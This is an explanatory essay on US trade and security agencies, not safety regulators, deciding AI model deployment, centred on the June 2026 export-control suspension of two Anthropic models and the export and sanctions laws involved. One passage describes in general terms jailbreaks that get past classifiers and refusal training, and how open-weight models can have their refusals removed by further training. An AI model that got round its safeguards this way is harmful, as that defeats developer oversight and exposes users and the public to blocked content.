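# When trade and national security agencies rather than safety regulators decide AI deployment

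## What separates a safety regulator from a trade or security agency?

A safety regulator is an agency whose statutory task is to prevent a product from harming its users and the public. The United States has one for medicines and another for aircraft, but none for advanced AI models. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to take two of the most capable models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could no longer access its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Commerce withdrew the requirement in a letter of 30 June, which is quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic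 announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) copied to his blog. Safety regulators routinely pull products over suspected flaws, but in this case a trade department did so under export law.

### How a safety regulator works

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that the administration was studying a security review of AI models before release. Hassett compared the review to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

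Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce until an approval is in effect, and the applicant has to file full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow the FDA to refuse approval if test results show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The FDA can therefore refuse a drug even when nothing is known against it. The applicant bears the burden of proof but knows in advance what has to be proved.

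The same law also limits the agency. According to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the procedure Congress set in 1938 allowed the FDA to refuse or suspend an application only after notice and a hearing. A court could then review the order on the administrative record, meaning the evidence and reasoning behind it. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that drugs be effective as well as safe. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Gasch considered the case of a firm whose drug the FDA had rejected without a hearing, on the ground that the firm had submitted no "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The firm knew the reason for the refusal and could dispute it in court.

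The FDA has many options between approving a drug and banning it. It can require further studies after a drug goes on sale, guides for patients or doctors, and limits on distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018). It also publishes information on drug safety. The FDA says it inspects the factory before approving a drug and monitors the drug for years afterwards. The health secretary can suspend an approval at once on finding an imminent hazard to public health, and the maker then gets an expedited hearing.

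Aviation works similarly. A manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets published airworthiness standards. If a fault turns up in service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a public and binding rule that may require only an inspection or a replacement part. A pilot or airline that loses its certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that also investigates crashes.

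None of this guarantees good decisions. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and after the second fatal crash, in March 2019, it grounded the aircraft later than most other countries' regulators did. The grounding covered the whole fleet and lasted twenty months. When the FAA lifted it, though, it published a directive listing the new software, the wiring change and the test flight that each aircraft needed. Airlines, rival manufacturers and bereaved families could therefore read what the agency thought had gone wrong and dispute it.

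### What trade and security agencies are for

An export-control office, unlike a safety regulator, decides which foreign buyers may have an item, based on what they could do with it against the country's interests. In the United States, this office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It decides on licences by looking at the item, the destination and the recipient. BIS may refuse a licence for a safe, working machine tool because the customer supplies a foreign army. Unlike drugs, which need approval before they can be sold, most American goods can be exported without a licence until a rule or a letter from BIS requires one. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on public comment and court review, reasoning that foreign policy cannot wait for either. BIS answers to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department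 also promotes American business.

A defence department runs the armed forces and buys what they need. It has no general power over what a company sells to others, and its influence over a supplier comes mostly from being a very large customer. The American department answers to the president as commander-in-chief and to the committees of Congress that write its budget and governing legislation.

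The National Security Agency (NSA) is a signals-intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. When it finds a flaw in widely used software, it has reason to get the flaw fixed, but it can sometimes use the flaw to break into someone else's system, which gives it good reason to keep what it knows secret. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and answers to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. The intelligence committees of Congress oversee it, largely in closed session.

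A safety regulator differs from a trade or security agency in the law it works under. Independence from the president is not the difference, since the president can dismiss the head of the FDA too. A drug company can read the test its product has to pass, gets reasons if the product fails, and can challenge those reasons in court. A company that receives an export-control order may have none of these protections. Officials can deny them without breaking their own rules, because the system exists to keep goods and technology from adversaries, who would also read the reasons.

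### The bodies that deal with AI models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which divides federal work on the security of advanced AI among several departments. Most of the roles in the table below come from the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The table also includes BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the order does not mention.

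| Body | Where it sits | Main task, and its part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Commerce Department | Runs export controls; the office behind the June order |
| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Tests advanced models by agreement with developers |
| Defense Department | Cabinet department | Runs the armed forces; buys AI systems and can bar suppliers |
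| NSA | Defense Department | Signals intelligence; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", the ones eligible for government review before release |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Protects civilian federal networks; helps design the review of models |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Federal finances and sanctions; leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
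| National Cyber Director | White House | Coordinates cybersecurity policy; advises on the review of models |

The executive order on AI calls the Defense Department the "Department of War" throughout. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this is a secondary name, which another executive order introduced in September 2025.

CAISI does the work that most resembles a safety regulator's, but it has no power to stop a release. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as the government's "voluntary testing ground". Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Its leaders serve at the pleasure of the commerce secretary.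 It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* recorded the change of name. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar apparent shift across federal policy, from AI safety, such as getting models to act in line with human values, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. Under the executive order, NIST, CAISI's parent body, is only consulted in the review of models, and the director of the NSA decides which models to cover.

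A newer White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, now sits above these bodies. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), six companies have promised the task force that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December. An intelligence chief is therefore presiding over a familiar safety measure. The promises are voluntary. Duball's report on the accord behind them is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

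As of December 2026, no federal statute gives these bodies, or any other, the authority to license AI models. The executive order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Earlier in the year, according to IAPP, the White House had urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bills that would set up a regulator as proposals still waiting for Congress to act, and the few binding rules written for frontier developers come from states. This is why LawAI, a legal research group, called the June order a "de facto licensing regime". Anthropic needed the government's permission to go on serving foreign users, as a drug maker needs permission to sell, but Congress had never said what an AI company must show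 to get it.

### How a company deploys a model, and where an agency can step in

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent. Customers use these models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Either way, the model runs on the company's servers and the customer receives only the output.

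Every request passes through the company's machines, so the company can inspect it. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category, such as working code for attacking a computer network. Developers also train the main model to refuse such requests, and they watch for suspicious usage patterns and close accounts.

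Jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to do what these safeguards are meant to block. In its statement, Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden material in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of it. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant. It says it aimed to keep jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this on the day it lost the product. If its suspicion is right, however, an agency that treats any jailbreak as grounds for recall could recall every model on the market.

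Some developers instead publish the weights, which is called open-weight release. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private machines and remove its refusals with some further training. The developer can't see this happening or stop it by closing an account, and a government can't recall the copies. An order to suspend access, like the one in June, works only on a model that a company still hosts. An agency can do little about an open-weight model after its release, so it has to act before then.

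An agency can control deployment without an outright ban. The June order was formally a licence requirement for foreign nationals, but it effectively prohibited access for Anthropic's customers. Delay is a milder measure. Under the executive order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, so it has a say in who gets the model first. Commerce has similarly used its export powers to authorise release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An agency might also allow a release on conditions, such as closer monitoring of users, much as the FDA limits how some drugs are distributed.

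The government can also refuse to buy a product, which leaves it on sale to everyone else. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company had sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser recounts that Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, went further and announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. This gave him partial control over which AI models thousands of private contractors used.

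## Why would it matter which agency decides?

Officials at an export-control office and at a safety regulator could read the same test results for an AI model and reach opposite decisions, with both doing their jobs properly. Political scientists and lawyers have developed a theory of why agencies differ in this way, mostly by studying older bodies such as police forces, forest managers and drug regulators.

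### How a mission shapes an agency's decisions

In *Bureaucracy*, a study of organisations from the Central Intelligence Agency to public schools, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the everyday work on which its success depends. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), front-line staff, whom Wilson calls operators, define the culture through what they do and the habits they pass on, while executives defend the agency's turf and budget. A president can quickly give an agency a new duty, but the staff who carry it out will have learned their jobs doing something else.

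An agency's mission also affects which mistakes can get its officials fired. Underbelly's *wilson on bureaucracy belated review* (2013), a blog post on the book, quotes Wilson as observing that police administrators rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if officers beat a prisoner or ignore a call for service. Safety regulators have a similar problem. According to Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, Wilson noted that the FDA was reluctant to approve drugs whose side effects might lead to public denunciation. Patients harmed by an approved drug can complain to Congress, but nobody can usually identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner.

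An export-control official probably faces a similar imbalance. If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to break into a power grid, Congress would want to know who had approved the access, but if a hospital abroad lost access to a model that helped its doctors, few people in Washington would hear of it. Officials who promote exports do hear from the firms that lose sales. The Commerce Department employs both kinds of official, as well as the model testers at CAISI.

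Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains why agencies hold on to a narrow mission even after Congress widens it. Government often pays less than private employers, so an agency attracts good people by offering a cause they care about. It also tends to hire professionals trained in that cause, because managers can judge them more easily against a clear aim than a vague one. An agency that has relied on one profession for decades struggles to adapt when its duties change.

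An agency's priorities affect what it knows. Congress told the US Forest Service in 1960, and in more detail in 1976, to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber, but the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests could harm species such as the spotted owl. The Service was slow to compile information about the owl, which made it harder to hold the agency to its new duties. Biber also repeats Wilson's example of the FBI, which long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings. These were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and carried less risk of corruption.

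Biber takes the general rule from the economics of delegation. A principal, here Congress, gives an agent several tasks and rewards the agent for results the principal can see. Tasks are complements if work on one makes the others easier, and substitutes if it makes them harder. Some results are also harder to measure accurately than others. The theory predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and that conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency shares Congress's aims and no industry has captured it, because effort on the neglected goal reduces its visible results elsewhere. The theory fits government less closely than it fits private firms, for which economists first developed it. A firm can tie pay to output, but Congress has to rely on hearings, budgets and changes in an agency's jurisdiction, all of which take up its time.

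An export-control office can easily count the licences it refuses and the transfers it blocks, but the benefits lost by people denied access to a model are hard to measure. Protecting those benefits would mean granting access, which conflicts with the office's main task. Whether a model gives a sick person dangerous advice is also hard to measure, and is not part of that task at all.

### A worked example

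Suppose an agency restricts a model when the expected harm, which is the chance of harm times its size, exceeds the benefit lost by restricting it. A hypothetical model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and restricting it would lose $300 million in benefits. The expected harm is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, so an agency that counts the harm and the benefit in full allows the model.

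Now let *h* be the share of the harm that an agency credits and *b* the share of the benefit. The agency restricts the model when:

*h* × chance of harm × size of harm > *b* × lost benefit

| What the agency credits | Expected harm it counts | Lost benefit it counts | Decision | Chance of harm above which it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, all benefit | $200 million | $300 million | Allow | 3% |
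| All harm, a fifth of the benefit | $200 million | $60 million | Restrict | 0.6% |
| Half the harm, all benefit | $100 million | $300 million | Allow, by a wider margin | 6% |

The agency that counts only a fifth of the benefit restricts the model, even though it has read the evidence correctly, because it starts to act at a fifth of the risk that would lead an agency counting the full benefit to act.

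An agency can also give different weights to different kinds of harm. A security agency might count all the harm from a foreign cyberattack, but only a tenth of the harm that bad advice does to ordinary users and a fifth of a model's benefit. If the benefit is $300 million, the agency counts $60 million. It would restrict the model over a 2% chance of a $10 billion attack, because the expected loss is $200 million. It would allow the model if bad advice had the same chance of causing an equal loss, because it would count only $20 million of the expected harm. It would tolerate up to a 6% chance of that loss, compared with 3% if it counted all benefits and harms in full. The same agency can therefore be too strict about attacks and too lax about everyday harm.

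### Two agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

If an agency's mission matters this much, removing a conflicting duty should change its behaviour. Congress has tried this with nuclear power and aviation.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built America's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it as regulator, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the act split the AEC into the NRC and a new Energy Research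 and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The NRC (2014) has since claimed that with this separation the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the agency's early record was much less impressive. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

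The commission also reported that once NRC staff had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, they could license each plant without solving it. Utilities sent in reports of incidents, but the NRC had no systematic method of searching them for signs of danger. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the flow of emergency cooling water during an incident. An NRC inspector raised this in 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He eventually went to two NRC commissioners, who met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling water.

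Congress had removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC still had two conflicting jobs, licensing plants and looking for unsolved safety problems. Licences were easy to count, and a thorough search for problems would have slowed the licensing down. Biber's theory predicts that an agency will neglect the search under these conditions, even without a promotional mandate. The presidential commission concluded that the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, though the agency was only four years old at the time and the AEC had approved the plant's construction. After the split, the NRC could at least no longer defend a weak rule by citing a duty to build up the industry. But proposals for a new AI regulator should allow for the habits that its staff would bring with them.

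Congress narrowed the FAA's mandate in 1996 but did not split the agency. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had told the FAA both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts the criticism of this dual mandate after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996. That autumn Congress passed a law with a section entitled "Elimination of dual mandate". Some of the promotional role remained, since Biber quotes the U.S. Code of 2000 as still telling the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* therefore overstates the change when it says the law made the FAA responsible only for promoting safety. The agency also stayed inside the Transportation Department. Two decades later it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, so the narrower mandate did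 not guarantee sound decisions. It is hard to know whether the mandate improved decisions on average, because Congress changed so little else that a before-and-after comparison would reveal little.

The same law better illustrates how a security mission can lead to the wrong remedy. In *Statement on Signing the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, Clinton (1996) presented it as a way to make air travel more secure and fight terrorism, and cited the loss of TWA Flight 800 that summer. Its security provisions covered passenger profiling, baggage matching and background checks on screeners. The National Transportation Safety Board later traced the disaster to a fuel tank explosion, most likely set off by an electrical fault, which better baggage checks would not have prevented.

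### Reasons to doubt the theory

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested the theory on a broad set of American agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings of how well federal programmes met their goals. Regulators that also had other duties did worse on average. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) also found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. Even so, Carrigan argues that combining duties can sometimes work better than dividing them, because the tasks behind conflicting goals may need close coordination.

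Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, collected the government's revenue from it and promoted development. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department divided these missions among three agencies because it thought the missions conflicted. Carrigan thinks this view gives too little weight to politics, since the preferences of politicians and the public also shaped the original agency's priorities. Biber similarly concedes that much of the pressure on the Forest Service to cut more timber in the 1980s came from congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan. A new agency with a safety mission would have faced the same committees and president.

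Statutes, leaders and resources may therefore matter more than a department's name. A safety regulator with thirty staff and no power to demand documents would probably learn less about a model than a well-funded intelligence agency. An agency head who fears being fired for delaying a popular product may approve it whatever the agency's founding law requires. Congress could also require an export-control office to publish its reasons and give companies a hearing.

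The case for giving security agencies a part in these decisions resembles one that the Federal Reserve made after the 2008 financial crisis. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, told Congress that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that contact with banks gave the Fed data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that the New York Fed had officials inside Lehman Brothers and still failed to stop the bank from hiding its debts. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but gave consumer protection to a new bureau with no other task.

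A security agency may likewise know things about an AI model that a safety regulator does not. Suppose the NSA has intercepted messages in which a hostile group plans to use the model in the worked example, and this raises the best estimate of the chance of harm from 2% to 4%. The expected harm is now $400 million, so even an agency that counts the full benefit should restrict the model. An outsider who hasn't seen the intelligence and still believes the 2% figure would think the agency had overreacted, and couldn't distinguish it from an agency that ignores four-fifths of the benefit.

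### Three predictions

If Wilson and Biber are right, trade and security agencies should be more secretive about AI models than a safety regulator would be. Adversaries could read whatever the agencies publish, and officials can expect blame for revealing a weakness but seldom for withholding an explanation. It would be evidence against this prediction if the agencies published their criteria for restricting a model, or gave written reasons that a company could challenge in court.

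Their remedies are also likely to be blunter, meaning that they stop more activity than the danger requires. In the worked example, suppose that closer monitoring of users would sacrifice $50 million of the benefit and cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.6%. With full weights, monitoring costs $110 million ($60 million in remaining expected harm plus the $50 million of lost benefit), compared with $200 million for allowing the model without conditions and $300 million for banning it. An agency that credits a fifth of the benefit puts the cost of monitoring at $70 million and the cost of a ban at $60 million, so it chooses the ban. Blunt remedies alone would not prove that the agency's mission was responsible, because an agency may have no legal power to order anything milder. Cases in which it had a narrower option and passed it over are stronger evidence.

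The last prediction, which is more favourable to these agencies, is that they will produce better evidence than a safety regulator, but on a narrower set of dangers. They employ specialists in cyberattacks and weapons, and they can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about who might misuse it. They have much less reason to study bad medical advice or harm to children, for which nobody is likely to blame them. The prediction would be wrong if their tests for cyberattacks were no better than those of outside researchers, or if they studied everyday harms just as carefully.

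## Which legal powers can trade and security agencies use on an AI model?

Since Congress has passed no licensing law for AI models, an official who wants to block a release has to use a power that Congress wrote for something else, such as machine tools, foreign banks or wartime steel. These powers come from export control, emergency sanctions law, the rules on foreign technology in American networks, government procurement and the Defense Production Act. They differ widely in what an official has to show before using them and in what a company can do afterwards. BIS keeps its reasons secret under one statute and publishes them under another, so its mission can't fully explain the secrecy.

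### Export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) requires the president to control exports of American goods, software and technology, and their later movement between or within foreign countries. The president does not need an emergency or evidence of wrongdoing to use this power. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, the controls apply equally to sales, joint ventures and transfers within one company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

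Most export controls start from the Commerce Control List, a public catalogue that gives each item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A company can look up the item and its destination in advance to see whether it needs a licence.

An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of what the recipient will do with it. Part 744 of the EAR contains these end-use controls. Section 744.22, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is meant for a military-intelligence end use in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other countries. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. The section defines the end use narrowly, as developing, making, running or repairing certain military items in support of the intelligence arm of an armed force. BIS reviews applications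 with a presumption of denial.

The same part of the EAR also controls what Americans do, even when they export nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended these limits to specific activities in support of foreign military intelligence. An American company might therefore need a licence to perform a service for a foreign military intelligence agency. This control fits a hosted AI model better than the rules on shipping goods do, but it applies only to particular customers, not to the foreign public.

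BIS can send an exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement from then on, even if the exporter didn't already know of a prohibited use. Under section 744.22, BIS may do this for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for military intelligence in a listed country, or divert it there. The section doesn't specify how likely the misuse must be or require BIS to show the company any evidence.

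*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letters let BIS avoid the delay of public rulemaking. The government does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public rules have often followed. A letter formally only requires its recipient to apply for a licence, but few recipients can expect to get one under a presumption of denial.

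A company has a stronger right to reasons once it has applied for a licence. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse, the Export Administration Regulations require it to tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and to give the applicant 20 days to respond. The company can also appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. The licence requirement stays in force during both steps, so the product can stay off the market.

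### What counts as exporting a model

The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, but it does cover an engineer from India on a work visa, so a laboratory may need a licence before it lets such an employee see controlled material.

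Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. It is much harder to apply to ordinary use of a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

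BIS had long taken a similar view of remote computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A company could let foreigners use software hosted on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such access. Commerce nevertheless applied its June order to users of hosted models, and lawyers dispute whether it had the authority to do so.

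The EAR also exclude published software and technology. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download can generally rely on this exclusion. Export law is therefore weakest against open-weight models, which a government can't recall once they are released.

ECRA has a separate provision for emerging technology. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the president must run an interagency process to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The agencies may use classified intelligence, but they must also consider what foreign countries are developing, whether a control would work and how it would affect American research. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce can then control the identified technologies, and it may begin with an interim control, such as telling a company that it now needs a licence. When it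 sets the level of control, Commerce must consider the likely users and the countries already under restrictions.

An interim control can therefore take the form of a private letter, but the statute ties it to a technology that has been through this process. A government lawyer could answer that interim measures are meant to be fast, and that waiting for public comment would be too slow. The text supports the company more, since it refers to technology "identified pursuant to" the process.

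### Review by courts and Congress

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, and it lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. ECRA exempts export control from nearly all of the APA, including the whole chapter on judicial review. A company therefore can't use the APA to ask a judge whether BIS weighed the evidence sensibly, though it can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers.

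The 1979 law that ECRA replaced contained a similar exemption but softened its effect. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section records that Congress intended BIS's predecessors to propose new controls for public comment where practicable. Congress included no such statement with ECRA's exemption in 2018.

A company that disobeys the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has stronger procedural rights than one that complies, because the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty only after notice and a formal hearing, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. Few companies would disobey to get that hearing, given the penalties. The maximum civil fine in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. A wilful violation is a crime, with a prison sentence of up to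 20 years for individuals. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

Outsiders learn little about individual licence applications. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce withhold export-licence records that a research group tracking nuclear proliferation had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. It did so because the 1979 law kept information about licence applications confidential unless the secretary found that releasing it served the national interest. ECRA contains a similar rule.

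Congress gets advance notice of amendments to the EAR and an annual report on how the controls are working. A letter to one company doesn't amend the EAR, so it doesn't require advance notice. It probably also falls outside the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress but exempts rules addressed to a particular party.

### Chips, and the control on model weights

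Before June 2026, export law was applied to AI almost entirely through controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening those controls since October 2022, and in November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

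Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to issue the rule without prior notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule with an explanation and invited comments for 60 days afterwards. BIS may not have written the rule itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

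The November rule also clarified the status of an earlier control on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could also export closed weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries.

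On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce issued a press release about it. The web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Both said enforcement staff had orders not to enforce the rule. Two later accounts of the rule's end conflict, and neither is quite right. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025.

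A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the Diffusion Rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). GAO also decided that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

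BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts removed. The control on weights was therefore valid but unenforced for eighteen months, including the day Commerce wrote to Anthropic. No entry on the control list now specifically covers model weights, but BIS can still restrict their export through an end-use control or a letter.

### Emergency economic powers

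The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office usually carries this out. It publishes its orders and the names of its targets, although a target normally finds out only when the sanctions take effect. Courts can review the office's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they defer heavily on national security, and the government can show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

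In one respect, IEEPA suits hosted software better than export law does, because it covers transactions and the government doesn't have to show that any technology changed hands. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

But Congress has barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, partly because they thought the restrictions probably violated this exception, known as the Berman Amendment.

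The exception is harder to apply to an AI model than to a video app, because the Treasury applies it to works that already exist and a model composes its answer after the user asks. A company could reply that the model's weights already exist, or that a written answer is information no matter when it is produced. The exception also doesn't cover material under certain export controls against weapons proliferation and terrorism, which might matter for a model that can write cyberattack code.

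ECRA's section on emerging technology forbids the Commerce Secretary to use it on anything protected by IEEPA's exceptions, which include the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay is therefore too broad when it treats the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. If a court found that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce could not impose interim controls on them under the emerging technology section, though it might still have its end-use controls.

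### Foreign technology in American networks: the Kaspersky ban

In May 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, on information and communications technology and services. Under the rules that followed, Commerce can prohibit a transaction that meets two conditions. First, the technology's designer, maker or supplier must be owned or controlled by a foreign adversary, or subject to its jurisdiction or direction. Second, the transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China and Russia.

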